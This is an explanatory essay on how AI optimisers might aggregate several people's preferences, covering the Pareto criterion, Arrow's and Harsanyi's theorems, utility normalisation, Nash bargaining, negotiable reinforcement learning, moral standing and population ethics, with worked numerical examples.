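Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo have 100 loaves to divide, and each wants as much bread as possible. Giving Ana all the loaves is efficient, because any other division would leave her with less. Giving each person 33 and throwing one away is inefficient, because somebody could have had the last loaf. But the criterion doesn't rank the first outcome above the second, since Ben and Cleo prefer the equal shares, so an efficient outcome is not necessarily better than an inefficient one.

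Sen objects that the criterion ignores distribution. If the emperor Nero enjoyed watching Rome burn, the fire does not count as making things worse under the criterion, even if every other Roman suffered. Sen thinks we can be confident that Nero gained less than all the others lost, even if we can't compare everyone's utility exactly. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Sen also says that avoiding comparisons of utility between people makes it impossible to draw any interesting conclusions about inequality.

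Defenders can reply that efficiency is only a necessary condition for a good outcome. The criterion rules out waste, and some other principle has to determine whether giving Ana everything is better or worse than the other efficient outcomes. This is a fair reply, but an optimiser has to choose one efficient outcome. If its measure contains nothing beyond the criterion, who gets the bread will depend on an accident, such as which efficient outcome the optimiser finds first.

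### Starting from an unjust position

A rule that allows only Pareto improvements protects whatever people have at the start. If Ana begins with all 100 loaves, taking any of them from her is not a Pareto improvement, even if she stole them. Abolishing slavery was not a Pareto improvement either, because it made slave owners worse off. Crooked Timber's *Economics as a moral science* (2013) points out that the criterion does not depend on whether the starting point is fair, and that a gain for the ultra-rich alone qualifies as an improvement.

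The mistake here is using the criterion to veto change. The criterion compares any two outcomes without treating either as the starting point. Dividing all the bread equally and giving it all to Ana are both Pareto efficient, so a designer can choose between them without asking who had the bread first.

Economists have also used a looser test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, which makes it a "potential" Pareto improvement. If a new road earns Ana £100 and costs Ben £60, she could pay him £80 and both would gain. But the road passes even if she never pays him, which would leave Ben £60 worse off.

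### Private choices

The criterion can also conflict with personal liberty. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) starts from the idea that if you prefer pink walls to white, society should let you have them even if most people would prefer yours white. His minimal condition for liberty is that at least two people each have one private matter, a pair of outcomes that society ranks as that person does. Sen proves that no rule can always satisfy this condition while also respecting unanimous preferences and ranking outcomes without cycles.

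His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes, and two people called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, but would most like Prude to read it. If each man decides about his own reading, Lewd reading the book ranks above nobody reading it, which ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the ranking is circular.

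One way out is a contract in which Prude promises to read the book if Lewd does not. Each man then gives up his right voluntarily, and both get an outcome they prefer. But somebody would have to check that Prude was really reading, and an optimiser that imposed the outcome because both men *would* sign such a contract would not have obtained their consent.

Another way out is to ignore people's preferences about each other's private affairs, since the economist Julian Blau proved that the conflict arises only when people have such preferences. But ignoring all of them would be drastic, because it would also exclude a mother's wish for her grown-up son to stop drinking. Describing the outcomes more subtly doesn't help much either. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can persist even when each person understands the same events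 differently.

Sen thinks that liberty and unanimity each have to give way sometimes, and that people's political values should help decide when. Prude may believe that adults should choose their own books, in which case he wouldn't want his nosy preference to count. Comparing how strongly the two men feel would not settle the matter, because you have a claim to choose the colour of your walls since they are yours, however strongly other people feel. Sen's answer seems the most promising for a designer, but the machine would have to learn people's preferences and also what they think those preferences should be allowed to decide.

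### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Mongin separates the Pareto criterion from the principle that an outcome is better if it gives everyone more welfare, because people can prefer things that are bad for them. The philosopher John Broome, quoted on the web page *Pareto principle*, calls the criterion an "ill-begotten hybrid" because it links individual preferences with the general good. He thinks preferences should bear on what ought to come about, and the general good should depend on what is good for each person.

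Mongin's main objection concerns agreement for contradictory reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. For example, a poor country with old traditions is considering a bridge to a fast-growing, westernised neighbour, and two groups both want it. One group expects the bridge to end the traditional way of life, and would welcome that. The other loves that way of life, and expects the bridge only to make it a little more convenient.

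Some invented numbers show how odd this agreement is. Suppose the modernisers value the bridge at +10 if it sweeps away the old ways and −5 if it props them up, while the traditionalists value it at −10 and +5. The modernisers think there is an 80% chance that it will sweep away the old ways, so they expect the bridge to be worth 7. The traditionalists put the chance at 20%, so they expect it to be worth 2. But the modernisers gain on average only if the chance is above one third, and the traditionalists only if it is below one third, so no single probability would make both groups want the bridge.

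Mongin concludes that such agreement carries no weight. People's reasons conflict, so an observer who relies only on those reasons has no grounds either for building the bridge or for leaving it unbuilt. He extends this to a case without uncertainty, in which everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old ways and help the poor. "Cynics" want only the first effect and "sentimentalists" only the second, but each group thinks the bridge is worth having overall. This version is less convincing, because nobody is mistaken and refusing to build the bridge would give everyone an outcome they like less.

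Suppose people differ in both beliefs and values, and each maximises expected utility, the average utility of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Under some technical conditions, an observer who also maximises expected utility and satisfies the weak Pareto criterion must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. No such observer can satisfy the strong version. Many proposed optimisers maximise expected utility, so a designer who wants one to respect every unanimous preference faces the same problem.

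Mongin considers counting an agreement only when people also agree about which events are more likely and which results are better. This avoids the impossibility but can still mislead. Suppose an urn holds 90 black balls and 10 white ones, and two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even, counting zero as even. Someone who drew a white ball answers 10%, because the total is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball answers 90%. If both answer 10%, both drew white balls and the total is certainly even, but an observer who adopted their shared estimate would be 90% confident that it was odd.

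The mistake disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, because each can then work out what the other drew. A machine that questions people separately should therefore let them share what they know, or combine their information itself, before it relies on their agreement.

### Before and after a gamble

The obituary *Philippe Mongin* illustrates spurious unanimity with two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. War looks like a Pareto improvement beforehand, but at least one side will probably regret it afterwards.

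Economists of the "ex post" school, such as Peter Hammond, therefore apply the criterion to final results and not to gambles on which people's probabilities differ. The observer works out a social utility for each result from everyone's utilities, then uses her own probabilities to choose between gambles. Mongin complains that the school doesn't say where those probabilities should come from. He also sees merit in the objection that results are never really final. Victory in a war, for instance, is a gamble on what the peace will be like.

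An optimiser with better forecasts than anyone else could use this method to prevent wars that both sides expect to win. But the method would also let it overrule a unanimous wish based on its own forecast, and it would not need anyone's agreement to act even if that forecast were wrong.

Conflicts can remain even when people agree on the probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben can either have 4 units of utility each or toss a fair coin, with the winner getting 10 units and the loser nothing. The toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so both prefer it. Afterwards, the loser would rather have had the 4 units. A designer who gives most weight to consent would allow the toss, but one who cares about unequal results might not.

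### A partial ranking for AI systems

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) apply these ideas to AI. They distinguish direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also considers everyone else it affects. A recommendation system that keeps users engaged while polarising the public may be directly aligned with an operator who doesn't care about polarisation, but it is not socially aligned.

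In the ideal case, society has a complete ranking of every relevant choice and builds and controls the AI itself. Social alignment would then be no harder than direct alignment. But the Marquis de Condorcet showed in the eighteenth century that majority votes can produce circular rankings. Kenneth Arrow's theorem extends this difficulty to every way of combining people's rankings that meets a few mild conditions, including the Pareto criterion.

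Korinek and Balwit therefore settle for a partial ranking, made up of the comparisons that society generally agrees on. An AI system is socially aligned if its choices never contradict that ranking. To make the ranking less sparse, they would include judgements that nearly everyone shares, such as that it is good to save lives and wrong to discriminate actively against minorities. They see human rights as a common way to write down such a ranking, since rights settle some questions and leave others open. They also expect larger groups to agree on less, so a ranking for all humanity would have more gaps than one for a single company.

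Relaxing unanimity to a 90% standard can make group preferences circular. Suppose ten people rank ten outcomes. The first person ranks them in order from 1 to 10, the second ranks them from 2 to 10 and puts 1 last, the third ranks them from 3 to 10 followed by 1 and 2, and so on. Nine of the ten people then prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on until nine prefer 10 to 1. Unanimity never produces such a circle when each person's own ranking is complete and consistent. A 90% standard also allows nine people to approve an outcome that ruins the tenth, unless rights prevent it.

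Korinek and Balwit also warn that adding up everyone's utility may lead to an outcome that is worse by the Pareto criterion. This warning is mistaken for a fixed group of people. If somebody gains and nobody loses, the sum goes up, so the outcome with the highest sum is always Pareto efficient. Where the Pareto criterion doesn't rank the outcomes, Korinek and Balwit leave operators free to make some choices and leave others to political institutions.

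### Directions that many views accept

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, look for agreement between moral and political views instead of between individuals. They seek agreement on how policy should change if superintelligence is coming, even if the views differ on which policy is best. They compare this to a vector field, a map with an arrow at every point. Each point is a view someone might hold now, and its arrow shows which way that view should move. For example, socialists and libertarians start from very different opinions about how much the state should do for equality, but the same new circumstances might give both reason to want it to do more.

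One group of recommendations concerns efficiency. Bostrom and colleagues call an outcome inefficient if another possible outcome is better by the Pareto criterion. Superintelligence could make far more wealth possible, so on most views wasting the opportunity would be worse than usual. It could also destroy humanity, so most views support putting more effort into safety and into preventing a reckless race between developers.

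They also exclude recommendations that nobody would want everyone to follow. If superintelligence gave each of two countries a stronger reason to attack the other, "put greater emphasis on attacking each other" would fit both countries' reasoning, but neither would want both to follow it.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that their method fails if superintelligence has entirely different implications for every view. They also aim to be neutral between views and interests that are common among influential actors, so people without influence could lose from a change that all of these actors welcome. People who agree on a direction may still disagree about how far to go. Someone who hopes that superintelligence will save her from dying of old age may want it within her lifetime, while someone who thinks mainly of later generations may accept a century's delay for a small reduction in risk. Both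 want progress and safety, but that agreement doesn't settle whether to choose a fast and risky policy or a slow and careful one.

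## Weighting one person's preferences against another's

The Pareto criterion doesn't settle conflicts between people's preferences, which an optimiser serving several people will often face. Its designer therefore needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's welfare or utility into one ranking of outcomes. Two theorems from the 1950s narrow the choice. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule based on people's rankings alone can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. John Harsanyi proved that, with more information and some assumptions about consistency, the rule must be a weighted sum, but his theorem doesn't determine the weights.

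### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered rules that start from each person's ranking of the options and produce one ranking for society. Society's ranking must be complete and must not go round in circles. If there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society ranks it higher.
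- Nobody is a dictator, meaning a person whose preferences society adopts whatever everyone else wants.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The last condition is the most disputed. Suppose five people rank X, Y and Z, and each gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three people rank them X, Y, Z and the other two rank them Y, Z, X, so Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If those two people then move Z to the bottom, X beats Y by 8 to 7. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal because nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

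Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that a sympathetic observer who has only rankings should break the condition, because the ranking of other options is evidence of how strongly people feel. Someone who ranks X first and Y last out of a hundred options probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks them next to each other. This evidence is weak because, as Sen pointed out, many options may fall within a small interval, while a wide interval may happen to contain none.

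Arrow excluded better evidence by assuming that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics". But measuring each person's utility separately would not have avoided his impossibility result. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later result that extends the impossibility to cardinal utilities, numbers that show how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, as long as nobody can compare one person's numbers with another's. Separate measurements leave out interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person gains more from a change than another loses.

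### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's theorem uses people's preferences between gambles. Suppose Ann is indifferent between getting outcome C for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of her best outcome and a 40% chance of her worst. If her worst outcome has a utility of 0 and her best a utility of 1, then C has a utility of 0.6. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points of a temperature scale.

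The theorem assumes that each person maximises expected utility, that they all agree on the probabilities, and that society's ranking of gambles also follows expected-utility theory. It further assumes that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone is. Society's utility W must then have the form

W = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

where c is a constant, u₁ is the first person's utility and w₁ is the weight on it. If society also follows the strong Pareto criterion, the weights can all be positive.

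Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give a short proof, and a small example shows how it works. Ann and Bob, in that order, have utilities of (1, 0) for outcome A, (0, 1) for B, (0.6, 0.6) for C and (0.4, 0.4) for D. Whatever utilities society gives to A, B and C, some constant plus a weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's utilities will reproduce them, because the constant and the two weights are three unknowns in three equations. It remains to be shown whether the same formula also gives society's utility for D.

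A coin toss between A and B gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, and so does a coin toss between C and D. Ann and Bob are therefore both indifferent between the two tosses, so society must be too. Hence W(A) + W(B) = W(C) + W(D), which fixes W(D) at the value the formula gives. For every other outcome, a similar pair of gambles determines W from its values at the first three.

A different gamble shows that the weights must be positive here. A 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of B gives Ann 0.4 and Bob 0.6. C gives each of them 0.6, so Ann prefers C and Bob is indifferent. Society must therefore prefer C, which requires a positive weight on Ann's utility. A similar gamble shows that Bob's weight must be positive too.

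One objection is to the assumption that society follows expected-utility theory. Suppose two equally sick patients need the only dose of a medicine. Many people think tossing a coin is better than handing the dose to either patient. In expected-utility theory, the toss is worth the average of its two results, so it can't be better than both. A defender of the theorem can reply that having a fair chance is part of what happens to the patients, so a dose won by a coin toss is a different outcome from a dose handed over. But the designer then has to include fair chances in the measure.

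Sen objected that utilities taken from choices between gambles may not measure how well off people are. A cautious person and a bold one could enjoy an outcome equally and still accept different gambles for it. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain Sen's objections but emphasise another more, that Harsanyi's theorem extends badly to cases where people form their own probabilities.

### What the weights decide

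Even someone who accepts every assumption still has to choose the weights. Suppose that Ann and Bob must choose between A, B and C, and that society gives them equal weights. Multiplying all of Bob's utilities by three doesn't change any of his preferences. He still ranks B first, C second and A last, and he is still indifferent between C and a 60% chance of B with a 40% chance of A. But it changes the outcome with the highest sum:

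| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Sum | Bob, tripled | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

C is best on the first scale, and B is best on the second. C is the best choice only if a unit of Bob's original utility counts between two thirds and one and a half times as much as a unit of Ann's. The Pareto criterion doesn't help, because any move between A, B and C leaves either Ann or Bob worse off.

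Some sceptics conclude that there is no right answer, either for Robbins's reason or because the facts about each individual fit many different sets of numbers. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, replies that such comparisons are hard to know but not impossible. A designer has to use some scale either way, since adding up utilities without adjusting them means using the scale they came in.

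### From worst to best

A popular method gives each person's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. It selects C for Ann and Bob, but the result can depend on which outcomes count as possible.

Pearce imagines choosing between X and Y for five kindergarten children. Four prefer X and one prefers Y, so X looks better. A messenger then adds that the first four would each get 1,001 toys under X and 1,000 under Y. The fifth is dying of a disease that Y would cure, while X would leave her to a slow and frightening death. No child's ranking has changed, but practically anyone would now choose Y.

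Peitler and Schlag use this case to compare two versions of the scale. If the scale covers only the two options on offer, each child gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, which makes the method a majority vote. X wins by 4 to 1, so giving four children one extra toy each ranks above saving a child's life.

The other version covers every conceivable outcome, including ones in which one of the first four children dies. Death now scores 0 for every child, and 1,000 toys scores only slightly less than 1,001. The four children score X at 1 and Y at just under 1, while the fifth scores X at 0 and Y at about 1, so Y wins by nearly 5 to 4. But X would win again if more than a thousand other children each got an extra toy, assuming the last toy is worth a thousandth of the difference between death and 1,001 toys.

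The version that covers only the options on offer can also give perverse results when someone adds an option. Suppose Ann proposes E, which she values at 0.5 and Bob at −2 on their original scales. Both prefer C to E. But Bob's scores now run from −2 to 1, and rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 divides the differences between them by three. A now scores 1.67 in total, C scores 1.47 and B scores 1, so the group chooses A, Ann's favourite, instead of C. Bob can make C win again by falsely claiming that E is no worse for him than A.

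*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a LessWrong post, states that if a method of rescaling and adding utilities respects the Pareto criterion and has no dictator, it will depend on irrelevant options and give somebody a reason to lie about their preferences.

Scaling to all conceivable outcomes prevents Ann's trick, but somebody has to decide what is conceivable. If the list includes a thousand years of torture, a person who dreads torture unusually strongly will have less influence on where to put the park. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can choose the context freely could justify almost any decision. They recommend scaling to the available options for bargaining, where people want a fair share of what is available, and scaling to the whole setting for public policy.

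They also compare the 0-to-1 scale with money. A company sells to students and adults. If it can charge each group its own price, students pay $20 and get $10,000 of consumer surplus (what they would have been willing to pay beyond the price), while adults pay $35 and get $61,250. With a single price of $30, students get $2,500 and adults get $80,000. The single price is therefore better in dollars, by $82,500 to $71,250. On the 0-to-1 scale, 0 means that a group gets no benefit and 1 means that it can buy at cost. Separate prices score 0.25 for each group, or 0.50 in total. The single price scores 0.06 for students and 0.33 for adults, or 0.39 in total, so separate prices are better if the groups are the same size. Dollars give more weight to people who would pay more, whether because they want the product more or because they are richer.

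### Equal variance

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose a different scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mainly about someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they expect their arguments to apply to comparisons between people too. They aim to give every theory or person an "equal say".

They argue that the 0-to-1 scale fails because it depends only on the two extremes. Their example is Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism and 1% confident in a theory that forbids all lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, while the other theory classifies every act as either right or wrong. Putting both theories on a 0-to-1 scale makes a single lie as bad under the second as going from ten billion happy lives to ten billion lives of agony is under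 the first. On this scale, Sophie must not lie to a murderer at the door, even to save her family.

People can differ in the same way. Suppose Dan and Eve rate ten outings. Dan cares only about the sea, so he gives 1 to the five outings on the coast and 0 to the other five. Eve gives one outing 1, another 0, and the other eight roughly 0.5. In a choice between two outings, Dan often has a full point at stake, while Eve usually has almost nothing. Variance, the average squared distance of a person's scores from their mean, takes all ten scores into account. It is 0.25 for Dan and about 0.05 for Eve. Equalising their variances multiplies Eve's scores by a little over two relative to Dan's.

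Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues give two arguments for equalising variance. The first treats a person's scores as a point in space, with one dimension for each option. Somebody who gives every option the same score has no influence on the choice, so the distance from a person's point to the nearest point with equal scores measures their influence. If this is straight-line distance, giving everyone the same distance means giving them the same variance. Other measures of distance lead to other scales, including the 0-to-1 scale, so the argument depends on how good the reasons are for using straight-line distance.

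The second argument is based on voting power. A tiny increase in a person's weight should improve that person's expected result by the same amount for everyone, measured on the method's own scale. Only equal variance achieves this. But if all that matters is how often a person's vote is decisive, and not how much they gain when it is, the argument supports equalising the average difference between pairs of options instead. The three tentatively conclude that equal variance is the best method of this kind, because it follows from what they see as the most natural form of both arguments.

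Equal variance doesn't solve the problem of the menu. When Ann adds E, equalising variance over the four options also leads to A. If the scale covers only two options, equal variance is also a majority vote, so it still sacrifices the fifth child for the toys. With three options and three people, pairwise choices can form the cycles that Condorcet found. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues therefore prefer to calculate the variance over all the decisions a person might face, weighted by how likely each was before any evidence came in. They admit that this is much harder to use, and say they are describing the correct answer rather than a practical procedure.

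### Bargaining

John Nash's bargaining solution needs no common scale. It starts from a fallback, which is what each person gets if they fail to agree, and chooses the outcome with the highest product of everyone's gains over the fallback. If Ann and Bob both fall back to 0, the product is 0 for both A and B, and 0.36 for C. Tripling Bob's utilities raises the product for C to 1.08 but leaves the others at 0, so C is still chosen.

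The impossibility result for cardinal utilities doesn't apply to Nash's rule, because the rule's ranking of two outcomes can also depend on the fallback. Hall and colleagues apply the rule to electricity grids that can't accept all the solar power their customers generate. If the operator knows that losing a unit of power harms every customer equally, it can minimise the total loss. If it doesn't know how much each customer minds, it can use Nash's rule, taking as the fallback that the grid accepts no power from anyone. The grid then always accepts some power from every customer.

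However, the fallback has a large effect on who gets what. Suppose Ann could get 0.5 on her own and Bob could still get nothing. C now gives Ann a gain of only 0.1, so the product of their gains is 0.06. The best agreement is a gamble with a 37.5% chance of A and otherwise C. Ann's expected utility rises to 0.75 and Bob's falls to 0.375, although the strength of their preferences hasn't changed. A person who will starve without an agreement has little to bargain with. Bargaining may be a good way to find a deal that everybody will sign, but it is a poor way to find out who needs something most, and it rewards people for exaggerating their fallback.

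Nash's rule also conflicts with Harsanyi's assumptions. If A and B were the only options, with a fallback of 0, each would have a product of 0, but a coin toss between them would have a product of 0.25. Peitler and Schlag count this against the rule because they want a planner's ranking to follow expected-utility theory. Someone who thinks two patients should toss a coin for the medicine would count it as an advantage.

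### Judging how strongly people feel

The remaining method is to judge directly how much each person has at stake. In another version of Pearce's example, the messenger reports that the first four children didn't seem very interested, guessed that X would be better and asked to go back to playing. The fifth said that X would plunge her into a crisis from which she would probably never emerge. Pearce would lean towards Y. Such a judgement is a guess about what life would be like for each child, and more information can improve it.

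Direct judgement tempts people to exaggerate once they know that it affects the result. If Bob can get B by claiming that everything matters three times as much to him, Ann has a reason to make the same claim. One remedy is to give everyone a fixed number of votes to use across many decisions, so that votes used on a minor decision are not available for an important one.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty (2020)* tests such a budget, with moral theories as the voters. They decide whether to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save several others. When this was the only decision, the voters had nothing to save votes for, so the theory with the most credence determined the outcome however many people were on the track. When a second decision with unknown stakes followed, they saved votes for it if the first was relatively unimportant. A scheme based on equal variance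 responded to the stakes in both cases.

Real differences in intensity cause a different problem, because an optimiser that adds up utilities may give everything to the person with the strongest preferences. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" who gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Suppose the monster gets 10 units of utility from every loaf of bread and everyone else gets 1. The optimiser then gives the monster all the bread. If each person's utilities are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, going from no loaves to all of them is worth exactly 1 to each person, so a loaf counts the same whoever eats it.

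A man with severe burns resembles a utility monster, because he gains far more from a painkiller than the other people in the queue do. If the last dose can go either to him or to a woman with a mild headache, scaling each person's preferences from 0 to 1 across these two options produces a tie. Scaling across all conceivable outcomes favours him, because a headache is a tiny part of the woman's scale. Even that scale assumes that the distance between the best and worst possible lives is the same for everyone. Some people may be so even-tempered that their worst days are not much worse than their best, yet their preferences count for as much as those of people who swing between bliss and agony.

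Whether it is a mistake to give everyone equal say depends on what the scale is for. Cotton-Barratt and his colleagues distinguish three purposes: measuring how strongly people feel, treating them fairly even if some feel more strongly, and finding a workable scale when there is no fact to measure. They disagree among themselves about whether equal say is evidence of how strongly people feel. A machine that allocates painkillers should probably try to measure real suffering, of which doctors have some evidence besides patients' claims. Equal say is easier to defend for a machine that helps neighbours choose between a park and a library, where exaggeration is easy and a mistake does little harm.

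### When people make different predictions

The weights in Harsanyi's theorem stay fixed only because everyone is assumed to agree about the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what happens when two people who disagree about probabilities build a machine to act for both. He hoped to make sharing a powerful AI attractive enough that rival countries would not race to build their own. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) published a version of this work as *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

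Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners, here called Ann and Bob. Each owner gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Ann is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Ann when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second plan, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

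No fixed weights produce this plan. With fixed weights, the robot gives Ann the whole cake if her weight is more than twice Bob's, gives it to Bob if his is more than twice hers, and otherwise cuts it in half. The colour makes no difference, except possibly to break a tie.

The general result follows from writing out what the machine maximises. For any Pareto-optimal plan, there are starting weights for which the plan gives the highest weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, with each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Ann's expected utility adds up all the things the machine might observe, with each multiplied by the probability she gives it. Once the machine has made its observations, its next action can affect only the part of the sum that belongs to them. Ann's weight in that decision is therefore

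starting weight × the probability that her beliefs gave to what the machine has observed

and the same goes for Bob. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, the weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one, so Ann gets the cake. If they had agreed on the probabilities, both weights would have shrunk by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

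Small differences in accuracy add up over time. Suppose the machine observes a long series of yes-or-no events. Ann gives each "yes" a probability of 60% and Bob gives it 50%. If 60% of the answers are "yes", Ann's weight grows to about 7 times Bob's after 100 events and about 24,000 times after 500. By then, the machine would do almost nothing for Bob if it made Ann noticeably worse off, even in matters unrelated to the events he misjudged.

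Critch himself doesn't recommend running a machine this way. In an interview with Filan (2020), he described people who sign up because the plan looks excellent given their beliefs, then "end up getting really screwed over" because those beliefs were wrong. An institution that can afford better forecasts would gain control from those that can't. But a plan that ignores the differences in belief may look worse to both sides beforehand, and one of them may refuse it. Critch sees this as a trade-off between fairness and cooperation, and has no formula for the right balance.

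Mongin's objection to spurious unanimity applies here too. Ann and Bob both want the bet on the cake only because they expect opposite colours, and at least one of them will be disappointed. Someone who disregards such agreements can reject the bet and keep the weights fixed, but then has to choose whose probabilities the machine should use.

Critch's result also leaves the starting weights open. A machine that gives Ann a starting weight of 1 and Bob a starting weight of 0 satisfies it, even though it ignores Bob from the beginning. People may have reasons to misreport their beliefs as well as their utilities. Critch would like ways for the parties to share information before they commit, perhaps with Ann giving up some of her starting weight in exchange for what Bob knows. The more their predictions come to agree, the less their weights will shift.

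## Deciding whose good counts, how equally, and for how many people

Bob has no say in the machine's decisions if his starting weight is zero or if the designer never thinks of including him. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "standing" for being among those whose values count. Some researchers favour machines that follow the combined ethical views of society because they don't want programmers to impose their own views on everyone else. Baum replies that the programmers still have to decide whose views to include, how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. The decision about whom to include has to come first and can't be left to the process itself, which needs members before it can decide anything.

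In the United States, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Suppose a village of 60 adults and 40 children votes on whether children should have a vote. All the children and 25 of the adults are in favour. The proposal loses by 35 to 25 if only adults vote, and wins by 65 to 35 if everybody does. Each electorate approves of its own membership, so neither result shows which electorate was the right one.

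Future people probably have the most to lose from exclusion, because the Earth should remain habitable for a few billion years and they could vastly outnumber everyone alive now. Living people care about the future, but estimates of how much they care depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which the yearly discount on future gains and losses ranges from −6%, which makes the future matter more than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. He also discusses self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile varied by 13% in one study depending on their programming. A car that learns only from its passengers may drive fast and leave the pollution to everyone else, including future people.

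Animals can't tell us their views, so somebody would have to guess at them. Counting their welfare is easier, since there is evidence that many species feel pain. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and Baum warns that robots that learn their values only from humans could continue the abuses of factory farming or make them worse.

AI systems raise a further problem because software is easy to copy. Copies of an advanced AI could outvote humanity if each had the same standing as a person. But denying standing to all of them might exclude minds equal to people's own, which Baum compares to apartheid. A designer who adds up welfare instead of counting votes faces the same choice if AI systems can feel pleasure and pain.

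A group without standing may still have some protection, since parents usually look after their children's interests and many people care about animals. But such a group gets only as much consideration as its sympathisers choose to give it.

### The sum, the product, priority and the minimum

Suppose the designer has decided who counts and can measure everyone's welfare on a common scale, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. The simplest rule adds up the numbers. A priority rule gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off, for instance by adding up the square roots of the numbers. Nash welfare multiplies the numbers together, as Nash's bargaining solution does with gains over a fallback. The maximin rule ranks outcomes by the lowest number alone.

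| Welfare of two people | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2.73 | 3 | 1 |
| 3.5 and 1 | 4.5 | 2.87 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 8 | 3.65 | 7 | 1 |

The sum ties (2, 2) with (3, 1), while the other three rules rank the equal outcome higher. If the better-off person gets 3.5 instead of 3, the sum of square roots ranks the unequal outcome higher. The product does so only when that person gets more than 4, and the minimum never does. The product is also a priority rule, because ranking outcomes by the product is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms.

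Each rule gives results that are hard to accept in some cases. Maximising the sum would allow one person to lose 9 units, perhaps almost everything that made her life good, so that 1,000 others could each gain a hundredth of a unit.

An optimiser that follows the square-root rule can overrule a choice that affects only one person. Suppose a woman living alone can have 4 units of welfare for certain or toss a coin for 9 or nothing. The toss gives her 4.5 units on average, but the average square root is 1.5 for the toss and 2 for the certain outcome. The optimiser would therefore refuse her the toss, even though it could not be unfair to anyone else. Someone who accepts the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, and treats her welfare as her utility, would let her take it.

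If the optimiser multiplies people's welfare together, a single patient whose welfare is stuck at 0 makes every outcome score 0, so the optimiser has no reason to help anyone else in the hospital. Negative numbers are worse, because two people in agony, each at −10, produce a score of 100. The product is therefore usable only where everyone's life is sure to be worth living.

An optimiser using maximin would raise the worst-off person's welfare from 1 to 1.1 even if that lowered the welfare of a million others from 10 to 2. Arrhenius (2000) objects in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* that maximin lets a slight gain for one person outweigh a large loss for any number of people.

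### When the optimiser can change the population

A powerful optimiser would also affect how many people ever live. Suppose it can settle an empty planet in one of three ways, and the designer is choosing between total welfare, average welfare and a third measure. The third measure subtracts a "critical level", here 5, from each person's welfare before adding up, so a new life counts as an improvement only if its welfare is above 5.

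| Settlers | Total | Average | Total above a critical level of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 | 100 | 95,000 |
| 200,000 people at 1 | 200,000 | 1 | −800,000 |
| 1 person at 101 | 101 | 101 | 96 |

An optimiser that maximised the total would choose 200,000 people whose lives are barely worth living. This is an instance of what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that for any large population of very happy people, some much bigger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. He later imagined such lives as consisting of muzak and potatoes.

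An optimiser that maximised average welfare would produce a planet with one inhabitant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* also describes how averaging can favour adding terrible lives. If one person is being tortured at a welfare level of −100, adding a million people at −99 raises the average, so the optimiser would add them.

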